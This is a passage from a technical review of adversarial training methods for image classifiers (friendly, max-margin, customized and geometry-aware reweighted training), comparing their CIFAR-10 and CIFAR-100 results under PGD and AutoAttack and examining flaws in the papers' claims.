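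The 5.14-point loss under PGD+ looks large beside these figures, even though AutoAttack is generally the harder test. The recipes differed, and the GAIRAT comparison picked its checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy. A loss of about one point is the better estimate for CIFAR-10, but the larger figure is a warning that checkpoint selection can hide a loss of robustness.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, the trade-off is much worse. FAT loses 3.9 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 to gain 1.6 points of clean accuracy, and loses 4.3 to gain 7.6 on WRN-32-10. The 7.6-point gain is probably inflated, because the standard-training baseline has lower clean accuracy on WRN-32-10 than on ResNet-18, which suggests a poor run or poor settings.

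*Generalist++* also reports a simpler way to raise clean accuracy, averaging the loss on clean images with the loss on fully attacked ones. With WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, this gave 89.27% clean accuracy and 44.81% under AutoAttack, almost the same as FAT's 89.65% and 44.73%. The similarity makes sense if part of FAT's effect comes from leaving already misclassified images unperturbed, which also mixes clean images into training. With ResNet-18, FAT did better than the average, reaching 43.14% against 40.06% under AutoAttack at similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which method did better depended on the network. Early stopping seems to be at best a modest improvement on mixing in clean images, and the improvement depends on the setting.

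Whether FAT is preferable to TRADES depends on how much clean accuracy matters relative to robustness. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' runs on WRN-32-10, TRADES reached 86.36% accuracy on clean images and 53.40% under AutoAttack. FAT was 3.3 points higher on clean images and 5.9 points lower under AutoAttack.

FAT did outperform standard adversarial training on images with natural corruption. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested the same models on severe corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, that none of the models had seen in training. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, FAT scored 77.25% on WRN-32-10 and standard adversarial training scored 74.83%. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the scores were 47.55% and 42.10%. Some of this advantage comes from FAT's higher clean accuracy.

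FAT's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends heavily on the type of network. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested FAT on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The convolutional network had 81.89% accuracy on clean images and 52.00% under APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack. The transformer was more accurate on clean images, at 92.36%, but its accuracy under APGD was only 25.00%. Without a transformer trained on full attacks for comparison, we can't tell how much of that low figure is due to early stopping.

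## Training each example at its own attack radius

Friendly adversarial training uses the same maximum attack radius for all images, while max-margin adversarial training (MMA) and several other methods set it separately for each image. MMA is less robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A later method uses a radius of at least the usual 8/255 for every image the model already classifies correctly, and it beats standard adversarial training by about two points on the same test.

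### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues object to a fixed budget because a small one leaves the model fragile, a large one costs clean accuracy, and no single value suits every image. They try to enlarge each image's margin directly. The margin is the size of the shortest successful perturbation δ*, the smallest change that raises some wrong logit to the level of the correct one. MMA minimises

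$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\ +\ \beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

where d is the margin, d_max is a cap on it, and β balances the two sums. A classic support vector machine enlarges the smallest margin in the training set, whereas MMA enlarges the average.

The margin is hard to optimise because it is found by a search that depends on the model's parameters. Ding and colleagues find δ* for the current parameters, hold it fixed, and take a gradient step that lowers the loss at the perturbed example. They show that this enlarges the margin if the step is small enough.

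For a linear classifier, an update lowers the worst loss at an example's current margin if and only if it increases that margin. Let f be the score of a correctly classified input, let S be the sum of the absolute weights, and let the loss be −f. The worst loss within radius r is then −f + rS, which is zero when r equals the margin d = f/S. If an update changes f to f′ and S to S′, the worst loss at radius d becomes −f′ + dS′, which is negative exactly when the new margin f′/S′ is greater than d.

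The classifier from the earlier examples had weights 3, −2 and 1 and constant −0.88, and the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) had a margin of 0.02. Its nearest boundary point is (0.48, 0.42, 0.28). A gradient step of size 0.01 on the loss at that point adds 0.0048, 0.0042 and 0.0028 to the weights and 0.01 to the constant. The input's score rises from 0.12 to 0.135, while S, the sum of the weights' absolute values, rises only from 6 to 6.003. The margin therefore grows from 0.0200 to 0.0225, or from 5.1 levels to 5.7.

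The equivalence fails when the attack radius is larger than the margin, because lowering the worst loss can then shrink the margin. At 8/255 the worst loss of the original classifier is −0.12 + 6 × 0.0314 = 0.068. Halving the weights and setting the constant to −0.45 gives a score of 0.05 and lowers the worst loss to 0.044, but the margin shrinks from 0.020 to 0.017. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that lowering the worst loss raises a lower bound on the margin when the radius is below the margin. When the radius is above the margin, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may grow or shrink.

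For a smooth network, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters is a negative multiple of the gradient of the loss at δ*. The published formula omits the minus sign, but the algorithm updates the parameters in the right direction. The multiple is larger in magnitude where the loss is less steep around the boundary point. ReLU networks are not smooth, and for them Ding and colleagues prove only that some direction in parameter space both lowers the loss at δ* and enlarges the margin.

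### The search, the cap and the misclassified images

The gap between the top two logits gave unstable gradients in practice, so MMA uses a smoothed version that combines all the wrong logits. The smoothed gap is zero where the correct class has a probability of one half, so every image trained at such a point has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, regardless of how far the point is from the original image. If several wrong classes share the other half, the model still classifies the point correctly. MMA therefore often trains on points slightly short of the true boundary, whereas early-stopped PGD ends slightly past it.

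To find the point, MMA runs ten PGD steps with the image's margin from the previous epoch as the budget. It then uses ten bisection steps along the direction of the resulting perturbation to find the length at which the smoothed gap is zero. Like any attack, this can overestimate the margin.

Once an image's margin reaches the cap d_max, the image drops out of the adversarial part of the loss. Ding and colleagues tried caps of 12, 20 and 32 levels, all above the usual test budget of 8. No CIFAR-10 model comes close to a margin of 32 levels on most images, yet training with that cap still gave 84.36% clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training at a fixed 24 levels gave only 10.90%, about the rate of random guessing.

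When the model misclassifies an unperturbed image, the margin is zero and has no useful gradient. MMA therefore trains on the clean image with the ordinary loss until the model classifies it correctly.

Ding and colleagues also had to add a clean loss for the correctly classified images, with one third of the weight. Without it, the loss hardly changed between an image and its perturbed version, and PGD struggled to find δ*. At a cap of 32, the model trained without the clean loss had 53.70% accuracy under PGD attacks on itself, but only 46.31% once they added perturbations made against other models. The clean loss narrowed this gap from 7.4 points to 3.0. It is a symptom of gradient masking when perturbations made against other models fool a model more often than those made with its own gradients. Ding and colleagues thought masking unlikely, because a gradient-free attack on 100 test images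 never succeeded where PGD had failed.

### MMA's claimed robustness and AutoAttack

In their own test, they counted an image as robust only if it survived ten 100-step PGD runs against the model and the perturbations made against 31 other models. The figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, and attack budgets are in levels out of 255. The number after each method's name is its training budget or, for MMA, its cap.

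| Model | Clean | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| Standard, 16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| MMA, 12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

The case for MMA depended on its results on clean and attacked images taken together. With a cap of 32 levels, it matched standard training at 8 levels and did much better at 16, without the collapse in clean accuracy caused by training at 16. TRADES was still nearly six points ahead of MMA at 8 levels.

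There was also direct evidence that margins behaved as intended. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 training images in straight-line (ℓ2) distance. At the end of training, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05 under standard adversarial training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Standard training had left many hard images at the boundary while pushing easy ones beyond its own perturbation budget.

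AutoAttack lowered MMA's accuracy at 8 levels from 47.18% to 41.44%, below that of standard adversarial training. Most of the drop came from targeting specific wrong classes. In Croce and Hein's tests, an untargeted search on the DLR loss left MMA at 50.26%, while targeting each of nine wrong classes in turn with the same search left it at 41.74%. The untargeted search followed whichever wrong class was leading and missed adversarial examples that the targeted searches found.

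MMA did better in other settings. Under AutoAttack, its ℓ2 model scored 66.09%, close to the claimed 66.18%, and MMA scored 91.40% on MNIST, compared with 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Maximising margins therefore does not always inflate measured robustness, but it did for the budget and dataset that most papers report.

In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) re-ran MMA on a larger network, WRN-34-10, and found the same weakness. MMA's accuracy was 1 point higher than that of standard adversarial training under PGD-20 (57.12% against 56.12%) and 2.6 points higher under the CW attack, but 7.4 points lower under AutoAttack (44.52% against 51.92%).

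### Simple and complex ways to maximise margins

Other margin-maximising methods differ in how carefully they estimate margins. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) broke a simple method and a complex one into their components to find out which components matter.

The simple method, by Elsayed and colleagues, needs no attack during training. It estimates the margin as a logit gap divided by a gradient term, the same linear approximation DeepFool uses, and penalises estimates below a threshold. Differentiating the gradient term with respect to the parameters takes a lot of computation, so the method treats that term as a constant in each update.

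Xu and colleagues' dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) uses the FAB attack to find a point on the decision boundary. Its penalty grows exponentially as the margin shrinks, applies only to correctly classified images, and starts after a burn-in period of ordinary training. DyART uses a smoothed boundary, as MMA does, and computes the gradient of the margin in closed form, including the scaling factor that MMA leaves out.

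Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a fairly small convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and added DyART's components to the simple method. They left out the weight averaging and ten million synthetic images used in the original DyART experiments, since either would have confounded the comparison. For each configuration, they searched over hyperparameters and reported the model with the highest accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. The figures are percentages, and the attack budget is 8/255.

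| Configuration | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, weight 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB estimates | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB estimates and smoothed boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
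| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty greatly help robustness, that more accurate margin estimates do not necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient of the margin does. The AutoAttack results support much less than this. No variant of the simple method had any real robustness, so the differences in the middle column mostly measure how well each variant kept one attack from finding its adversarial examples. The variant with 49.26% accuracy under that attack scored higher than DyART, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.13%.

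Treating the denominator as constant probably causes the masking. Scaling up all the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, but it increases the margin computed with a fixed denominator. Training can therefore keep scaling up the logits until the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and a penalty weight of 1,000 strongly encourages this.

The evidence for the accurate gradient is also indirect, since no run added it alone. DyART combined it with every other component, and only that combination worked. Even then, the result depended on the settings. The DyART model with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, had 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack. The experiment is good evidence that the low-compute approximation fails on this network, but it doesn't show which part of DyART fixes the problem. With the fix, clean accuracy was about 16 points lower than with ordinary training.

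### Customized adversarial training

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) sets budgets by trial and error instead of estimating margins. Each image starts with a budget of zero. Whenever it comes up in training, PGD attacks it with its current budget plus a small increment. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger budget, up to a ceiling; otherwise its budget stays the same. The model then trains on the same perturbed image, so the search adds almost no computation. The budget never shrinks, even if the model later becomes more fragile around that image.

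Their motivating example is a linear classifier on two groups of points with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right boundary, but a budget of 4 badly distorts it, because no line can keep every point that far away. They also trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at different budgets and tested each model at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% in every case. On test images it was 69.79% for a training budget of 0.01 and 66.04% for 0.03, so the model trained with the larger budget generalised worse even though it could fit the training images.

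Customized adversarial training also changes the labels. Standard training asks for full confidence in the correct class however far the image has moved, yet a good model should be undecided about an image at the boundary. For an image with budget εᵢ, the target becomes

$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\epsilon_i\,u$$

where u is a random probability distribution over the classes and c is a constant. Larger budgets get softer labels. Cheng and colleagues report that the varying budgets do not work well without this step.

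Cheng and colleagues claimed 73% accuracy under PGD and 71% under CW on CIFAR-10, with 93.48% clean accuracy, when the best earlier model had 58.6% and 56.8%. These figures don't deserve much trust without an AutoAttack test. In their own runs, they noticed that soft labels tend to help a model more against PGD than against CW, so they added a CW-style term to the training loss, which brings training closer to one of the two test attacks. Croce and Hein's evaluation at a budget of 8/255 included six deterministic CIFAR-10 models with more than 90% clean accuracy. The original papers claimed robust accuracies of up to 68.7% for these models, but none kept more than 37% under AutoAttack.

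### The smallest step that flips the label

In single-step adversarial training, which replaces PGD with one FGSM step to save time, choosing a radius for each image is instead meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting. This is a sudden failure in which the model resists the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which, around epoch 13, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images while test accuracy under PGD-10 plunged. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero after 19 epochs.

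Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trace the collapse to the fixed step length. Because training uses only the point at the end of the step, a model can learn to classify that point correctly while misclassifying points between it and the original image, which a multi-step attack easily finds. Their method keeps the FGSM direction but trains on each image at the smallest step in that direction that flips the predicted label. Testing shorter steps requires extra predictions but no extra gradients, so the method takes less compute than PGD.

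Two other results fit this account. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. A step that overshoots a nearby region of high loss would have this effect. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) split the training images by the size of their gradients. With a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255, training collapsed on the images with the largest gradients but not on those with the smallest. The paper's method, which also sets the step for each image, tolerated larger steps without collapsing.

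MMA uses the shortest successful perturbation to estimate the margin, whereas Kim, Lee and Lee use it to stop the model from resisting full-size perturbations while misclassifying smaller ones. Their method repairs training with a fast attack, and its natural competitor is PGD training, which avoids the collapse in robustness but takes more computation.

### Larger budgets for robust examples

Fakorede and colleagues argue that low-loss images yield weak adversarial examples in standard adversarial training, and that a larger attack budget would make those examples stronger. Under a linear approximation, an attack of a given size raises the loss more for an image that already has a high loss. The approximation assumes that images with higher loss also have larger input gradients, which is true of a linear classifier but not guaranteed for a deep network.

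They set the budget by the gap between the probability of the correct class and the highest wrong one, measured on the clean image:

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\exp\Big(\alpha\big[p_{y_i}(x_i)-\max_{k\ne y_i}p_k(x_i)\big]\Big),\qquad \epsilon=8/255$$

The gap lies between −1 and 1, so with α = 0.58, the value they used with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, budgets can range from 4.5 to 14.3 levels. An image with probabilities of 0.95 for the correct class and 0.03 for its nearest rival gets 13.6 levels. One with 0.40 and 0.35 gets 8.2, and a misclassified one with 0.20 and 0.70 gets 6.0.

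A second version replaces the gap with the spread of all the class probabilities around the correct class's probability, and its radius never goes below 8 levels. It ranks images differently. With ten classes and α = 0.62, the radius is about 9.7 levels for an image that the model confidently misclassifies and 8 for one on which it is completely undecided. The two versions still perform almost equally well.

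Training uses a budget of 4/255 for every image in the first 80 of 110 epochs, then switches to individual budgets. The table compares the first version with standard adversarial training, using averages over three runs and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Data and network | Clean, standard | Clean, varied budgets | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, varied budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.10 | 83.78 | 47.95 | 49.96 |
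| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 86.21 | 86.82 | 51.92 | 54.16 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.27 | 91.45 | 45.94 | 49.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 48.83 | 51.21 | 17.91 | 19.75 |

The gain under AutoAttack is 1.8 to 3.8 points, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10 the gain under PGD-20 was 3.1 points, and most of it remained under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. On the same network, the same budgets added 1.3 points to TRADES and 2.7 to MART under AutoAttack.

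Part of the clean accuracy comes from the easy start. With α = 0.1, the budgets stayed between 7.2 and 8.8 levels, almost uniform, and the model reached 88.93% clean accuracy and 51.67% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher than with standard training, at nearly the same robustness. Raising α to 0.58 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5. Without the easy start, varied budgets reached 53.87% under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy fell to 84.39%.

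Raising α also raises the average budget, because a model classifies most of its training images correctly. Fakorede and colleagues do not report a run with the same easy start followed by one larger budget for all images. So their results show that larger budgets late in training can help, but not that they should go to the images the model classifies confidently in particular.

### Where the two allocations agree and conflict

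MMA and Fakorede et al.'s method both give fragile images smaller budgets than safe ones, because a fixed budget suits neither group. They differ in their criteria for which images are fragile and for when a safe image has had enough training. The table shows how each treats four kinds of image, for an MMA cap of 12 levels and α = 0.58.

| Clean image | MMA | Fakorede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
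| Misclassified | no perturbation | 4.5 to 8 levels |
| Correct, boundary 3 levels away | about 3 levels | 8 to 14.3 levels |
| Correct, boundary 10 levels away | about 10 levels | 8 to 14.3 levels |
| Correct, boundary 20 levels away | clean loss only | 8 to 14.3 levels |

The two approaches conflict most on an image that the model classifies correctly but that lies 3 levels from the boundary. MMA trains it at the boundary and tries to move the boundary slightly farther away with each update. Fakorede and colleagues' formula uses only the clean probabilities, so it treats the image as robust and assigns it an attack radius of at least 8 levels. Correctly classified images within 8 levels of the boundary make up the boundary error that TRADES isolates. Moving such an image's boundary from 3 levels to 5 raises the average margin, which is MMA's goal, but doesn't raise robust accuracy at 8/255,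 because the image can still be misclassified within that radius.

MMA stops adversarial training on an image 20 levels from the decision boundary, because more distance would not improve its objective. The other method keeps training on the image with a budget that may exceed 8 levels. The image already passes the test, so any benefit has to come from the model's behaviour on other images.

The two methods have the same aim for images that the model misclassifies even without an attack, since a full-strength attack would only add to a loss that is already high. Their aims also coincide when the attacker's budget is unknown, because both train some images beyond 8/255. The AutoAttack results at 8/255 suggest training every correctly classified image with at least the test budget, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Weighting methods such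 as GAIRAT keep 8/255 for every image and give more weight to the loss on fragile ones.

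## GAIRAT: weighting by the number of attack steps needed

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) attacks every image with the same budget and number of steps as standard adversarial training, but weights each image's loss differently. An image that the attack fools quickly gets a large weight, and an image that resists gets a weight close to zero. Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2021). They aimed for higher robustness at the same clean accuracy, the reverse of friendly adversarial training's goal. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT gained nearly six points under PGD-20 and lost about one point of clean accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by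 ten in the PGD attack, which lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by almost ten points, to below that of standard adversarial training.

### The claim that networks run out of capacity

The argument for GAIRAT starts from model capacity, or how complicated a function a network can fit. After ordinary training, a network such as ResNet-18 can fit all the clean training images of CIFAR-10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of several sizes adversarially for 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and none came close to zero error on the attacked training images. Larger networks reduced that error only by a small factor. When they trained ResNet-18 at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, its error on attacked training images rose quickly with the budget, and at 16/255 it had difficulty fitting even the clean ones.

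Their explanation is that adversarial training has to keep the prediction constant over a neighbourhood of each image, and that the neighbourhood's volume grows exponentially with the number of input values, d. They give the volume as (1 + ε)ᵈ, which is about 10⁴¹ for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. This formula is wrong for the region PGD searches, which is a box with sides of 2ε and a volume of (2ε)ᵈ, far below one. Volume is also a poor measure of difficulty. For a linear classifier, the worst case over the same box can be computed with a single subtraction.

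The training curves are better evidence, but they don't show whether the network is too small or the training run is too short. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that either many more parameters or many more epochs would bring the error near zero. In Rice and colleagues' runs, too, robust accuracy on the training images was still rising late in training. The small benefit from larger networks could also mean either that the shortage of capacity is severe or that size was not the main limit.

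### Attackable and guarded images

If a model's capacity is limited, training should devote it to the images that matter most. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call an image attackable if a few PGD steps make the model misclassify it, and guarded if the model still classifies it correctly after most or all of the steps. They argue that attackable images lie near the decision boundary and so are the ones that help determine its position.

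To show that attackable images lie near the boundary, the GAIRAT paper examines a ResNet-18 after 30 epochs of standard adversarial training. The experiment sampled 1,000 training images from each class, counted the PGD steps needed to fool the model on each image, up to ten, and projected the ten logits onto two dimensions. In plots of pairs of classes, the attackable images mostly lay between the two clusters and the guarded images lay farther out. Some pairs overlapped much more than others. For example, cats and dogs were harder to separate than cats and ships.

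These plots show closeness in the model's outputs. A small change to the image is usually enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal logits, so some agreement between the step count and the position in the plot was to be expected. The plots also don't show whether attackable images are more useful for training.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recorded step counts for all 50,000 training images at every epoch of a standard run. The number of guarded images grew throughout and jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value. Robust test accuracy began to decline afterwards. They think the model then learned mostly from images it already handled, neglected the few it did not, and overfitted. They also measured the size of the loss gradient at friendly adversarial test images, as a rough gauge of how sharply the boundary bends there. The gradient size rose abruptly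 at each drop in the learning rate.

The timing fits their account, but a lower learning rate changes many things at once, and researchers still dispute whether easy images cause robust overfitting. Their own experiment fits less well. If a shortage of capacity led to robust overfitting, the smallest network, with eight layers, should have overfitted most, yet it overfitted less than ResNet-18. One possible explanation is that a small network also has fewer guarded images taking up its capacity.

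### The blocking effect

Cross-entropy already gives more influence to images that are hard for the model, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that extra weights are still useful because of what they call the blocking effect. The model always trains on the highest-loss version of each image, so it learns over time to prevent large losses in general. The size of the loss is then a weaker indicator of which images are important than it is in ordinary training.

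They argue for this effect without measuring it, but the arithmetic of cross-entropy makes it plausible. Suppose a batch has 128 images, and the attack makes the model misclassify 28 of them by a wide margin and none of the other 100. If the correct class ends with a probability of 0.05 on each of the 28 and 0.8 on each of the 100, the loss gradient on the correct logit has size 0.95 for each misclassified image and 0.20 for each of the others. The misclassified images are 22% of the batch and contribute 57% of the total gradient size, so the loss does give them more weight. The other 43% still comes from images that the model classifies correctly under attack.

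With ten classes, the loss can also rank images wrongly. An image with a probability of 0.2 for the correct class and less for every other class is classified correctly but has a loss of 1.61. An image with 0.45 for the correct class and 0.5 for a wrong one is misclassified but has a loss of only 0.80.

### Counting the steps

GAIRAT needs almost no extra computation to measure difficulty, because PGD already computes the model's output at every step to find the gradient. GAIRAT's version of PGD starts a counter κ (kappa) at zero and, before each of the K steps, adds one if the model still classifies the current image correctly. It always runs all K steps and returns the final image, as standard adversarial training does, along with κ, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the geometry value.

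In the linear classifier example used to illustrate FAT, the model classified the attacked input correctly at the first three checks and incorrectly at the fourth, so κ = 3. Multiplying κ by the step size of 0.007 gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 0.021, and the true distance is 0.020.

An image that the model misclassifies before any attack gets κ = 0. κ = K means only that the model was right at every check. The procedure does not check the image after the last step, so with K = 10, an image first misclassified after the tenth step gets the same count as one that would still be classified correctly after a hundred. The count also equals the smallest number of steps needed only if an image that has crossed the boundary stays across it. If a later step moves the image back, the count starts increasing again.

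### From counts to weights

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the best choice of weights an open question and require only that the weight never rise with κ. Their main formula is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1 and λ (lambda) shifts the curve along the κ axis. For K = 10 and λ = 0 the expression inside the brackets is simply 5 − κ. At κ = 3 it is 2, and tanh 2 is 0.964, so the weight is 1.964/2 = 0.982. At κ = 5 it is zero and the weight is 0.5. At κ = 10 it is −5 and the weight is about 0.00005. They also tried a gentler S-curve, the sigmoid of the same expression, and a straight line, 1 − κ/(K + 1). The table gives the weights for all three at K = 10 and λ = 0.

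| κ | tanh | Sigmoid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.636 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.455 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

All three curves lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount, and the tanh curve gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20. A smaller λ moves the midpoint to a lower κ, so fewer images get a large weight. At λ = −1, the weight is 0.5 at κ = 4. As λ fell, robustness under PGD-20 rose and clean accuracy dropped further. An infinite λ makes every weight one and recovers standard adversarial training.

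### Normalisation within a batch

The raw weights are all below one, so using them directly would shrink the parameter update. GAIRAT therefore divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch, which is the same as rescaling them to average one.

In the batch of 128 from the earlier example, let the 28 attackable images have κ = 3 and the 100 guarded ones κ = 10. The raw weights add up to 28 × 0.982 = 27.50 for the attackable images and 100 × 0.000045 = 0.0045 for the guarded ones. After rescaling, each attackable image counts 4.57 times as much as in standard training, and each guarded image 0.0002 times as much. The guarded images make up 78% of the batch but get less than 0.02% of the weight, so the model is in effect training on only the 28 attackable images.

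In this batch, the sigmoid would give the guarded images 2.6% of the weight, and the straight line 31%. The sigmoid, which scored best under PGD-20, thus comes closest to discarding guarded images altogether.

Normalisation also makes an image's weight depend on the rest of its batch. A single attackable image among 127 guarded ones would get more than 99% of the weight. If all 128 images are guarded, their weights are equal and rescaling sets each to one, so they get the full weight that GAIRAT is meant to avoid giving guarded images.

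Images that the model gets wrong without any attack receive the largest weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that images far on the wrong side of the boundary may be outliers that a method could discard, but they do not deal with outliers. The other methods so far weaken or skip the attack on such images. MMA trains on them unperturbed, and Fakorede and colleagues shrink the perturbation budget for them. GAIRAT attacks them with the full budget and then multiplies their loss, so a mislabeled training image would have as much influence as the method allows.

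### Where the count stops measuring distance

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe κ × α, the step count times the step size, as an approximation to the distance from the boundary. This approximation can hold only while the attack is still moving away from the original image. In their ResNet-18 runs on robust overfitting, the step size is 2/255 and the budget is 8/255, so four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the allowed region. A count of 10 would imply a distance of 20/255, although the attack never went beyond 8/255. In the runs on wide networks, with a step size of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, the fifth step reaches the edge.

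For the linear classifier, the attack stops changing the input once it reaches the edge of the budget, so with steps of 2/255 the count κ can only be 0 to 4 or 10. An input that scores 0.20 is 0.033 from the decision boundary, just outside the budget, and one that scores 1.32 is 0.22 away. Both get κ = 10. Counts from 5 to 9 arise in deep networks because the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so the attack slides along the edge of the budget until it crosses the decision boundary.

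The tanh curve falls most steeply between 4 and 6, where the count stops tracking distance. If an image has κ = 8, the attack found an adversarial example within the budget of 8 levels, so the model fails on that image by the usual definition of robustness. Yet GAIRAT gives the image a weight of only 0.0025, and gives far more weight to images on which the attack succeeds in three steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues make the related criticisms that the count depends on the path the attack takes and that some images with κ = 10 are still critical.

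### The burn-in period

Early in training the decision boundary is still shifting, so step counts are a poor guide to which images will matter. GAIRAT therefore begins with a burn-in period in which every weight is one. This period lasted 60 of 120 epochs for the wide network and usually 30 of 100 for ResNet-18. In both cases weighting began when the learning rate first dropped, which is also when robust overfitting sets in.

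Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the length of the burn-in period on ResNet-18. Shorter periods gave much more robustness under PGD-20 and slightly lower clean accuracy, while longer ones gave a small gain in robustness and no loss of clean accuracy. The choice of λ showed the same trade-off, so both settings control how far the method departs from standard training.

Compared with standard training, GAIRAT on ResNet-18 ended with higher error on attacked training images and lower error on attacked test images. The test error was also lower under several learning-rate schedules, on SVHN, and on two other networks. The higher training error is expected, because GAIRAT removes most of the weight from guarded images.

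### Results on wide networks

The main comparison comes from the same WRN-32-10 experiment on CIFAR-10 as the best-checkpoint results for FAT, with the same attacks at a budget of 0.031. GAIRAT and GAIR-FAT used λ = 0. The figures are medians of five runs, in per cent, and the rows for standard training and FAT are baselines.

| Method | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
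|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points under PGD-20 and 4.33 under PGD+, but lost 1.17 points of clean accuracy. The standard deviations for GAIRAT were about 0.6 or less, so chance does not explain the gains. Standard training peaked at epoch 60 or 61, right after the learning rate fell, while GAIRAT kept improving until epoch 90 or 92.

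These figures give weaker support to the claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting. Between the best and last checkpoints, its accuracy under PGD-20 dropped by 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 for standard training. Under PGD+, the stronger test, GAIRAT overfitted just as much as standard training, dropping by 5.3 points compared with 5.2, although its best accuracy was higher.

The gap between the two attacks' results is a further reason for caution. Switching from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered the robust accuracy of standard training by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint, and that of GAIRAT by 2.2. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps and found that the results had converged. This shows that more steps along the same gradients would not strengthen the attack, but the gradients themselves can be misleading.

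The gap is wider for the version built on TRADES. GAIR-TRADES counts steps during the label-free TRADES search and applies the weight to the loss on the clean image, on the grounds that the perturbed image takes its target from the clean one. On WRN-34-10, at the best checkpoint, it beat TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20 (63.32% against 56.43%) but by only 2.4 under PGD+ (56.77% against 54.33%). Its clean accuracy was 2.1 points higher. In a similar experiment with MART, applying the weight to the consistency penalty instead made little difference.

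### GAIR-FAT

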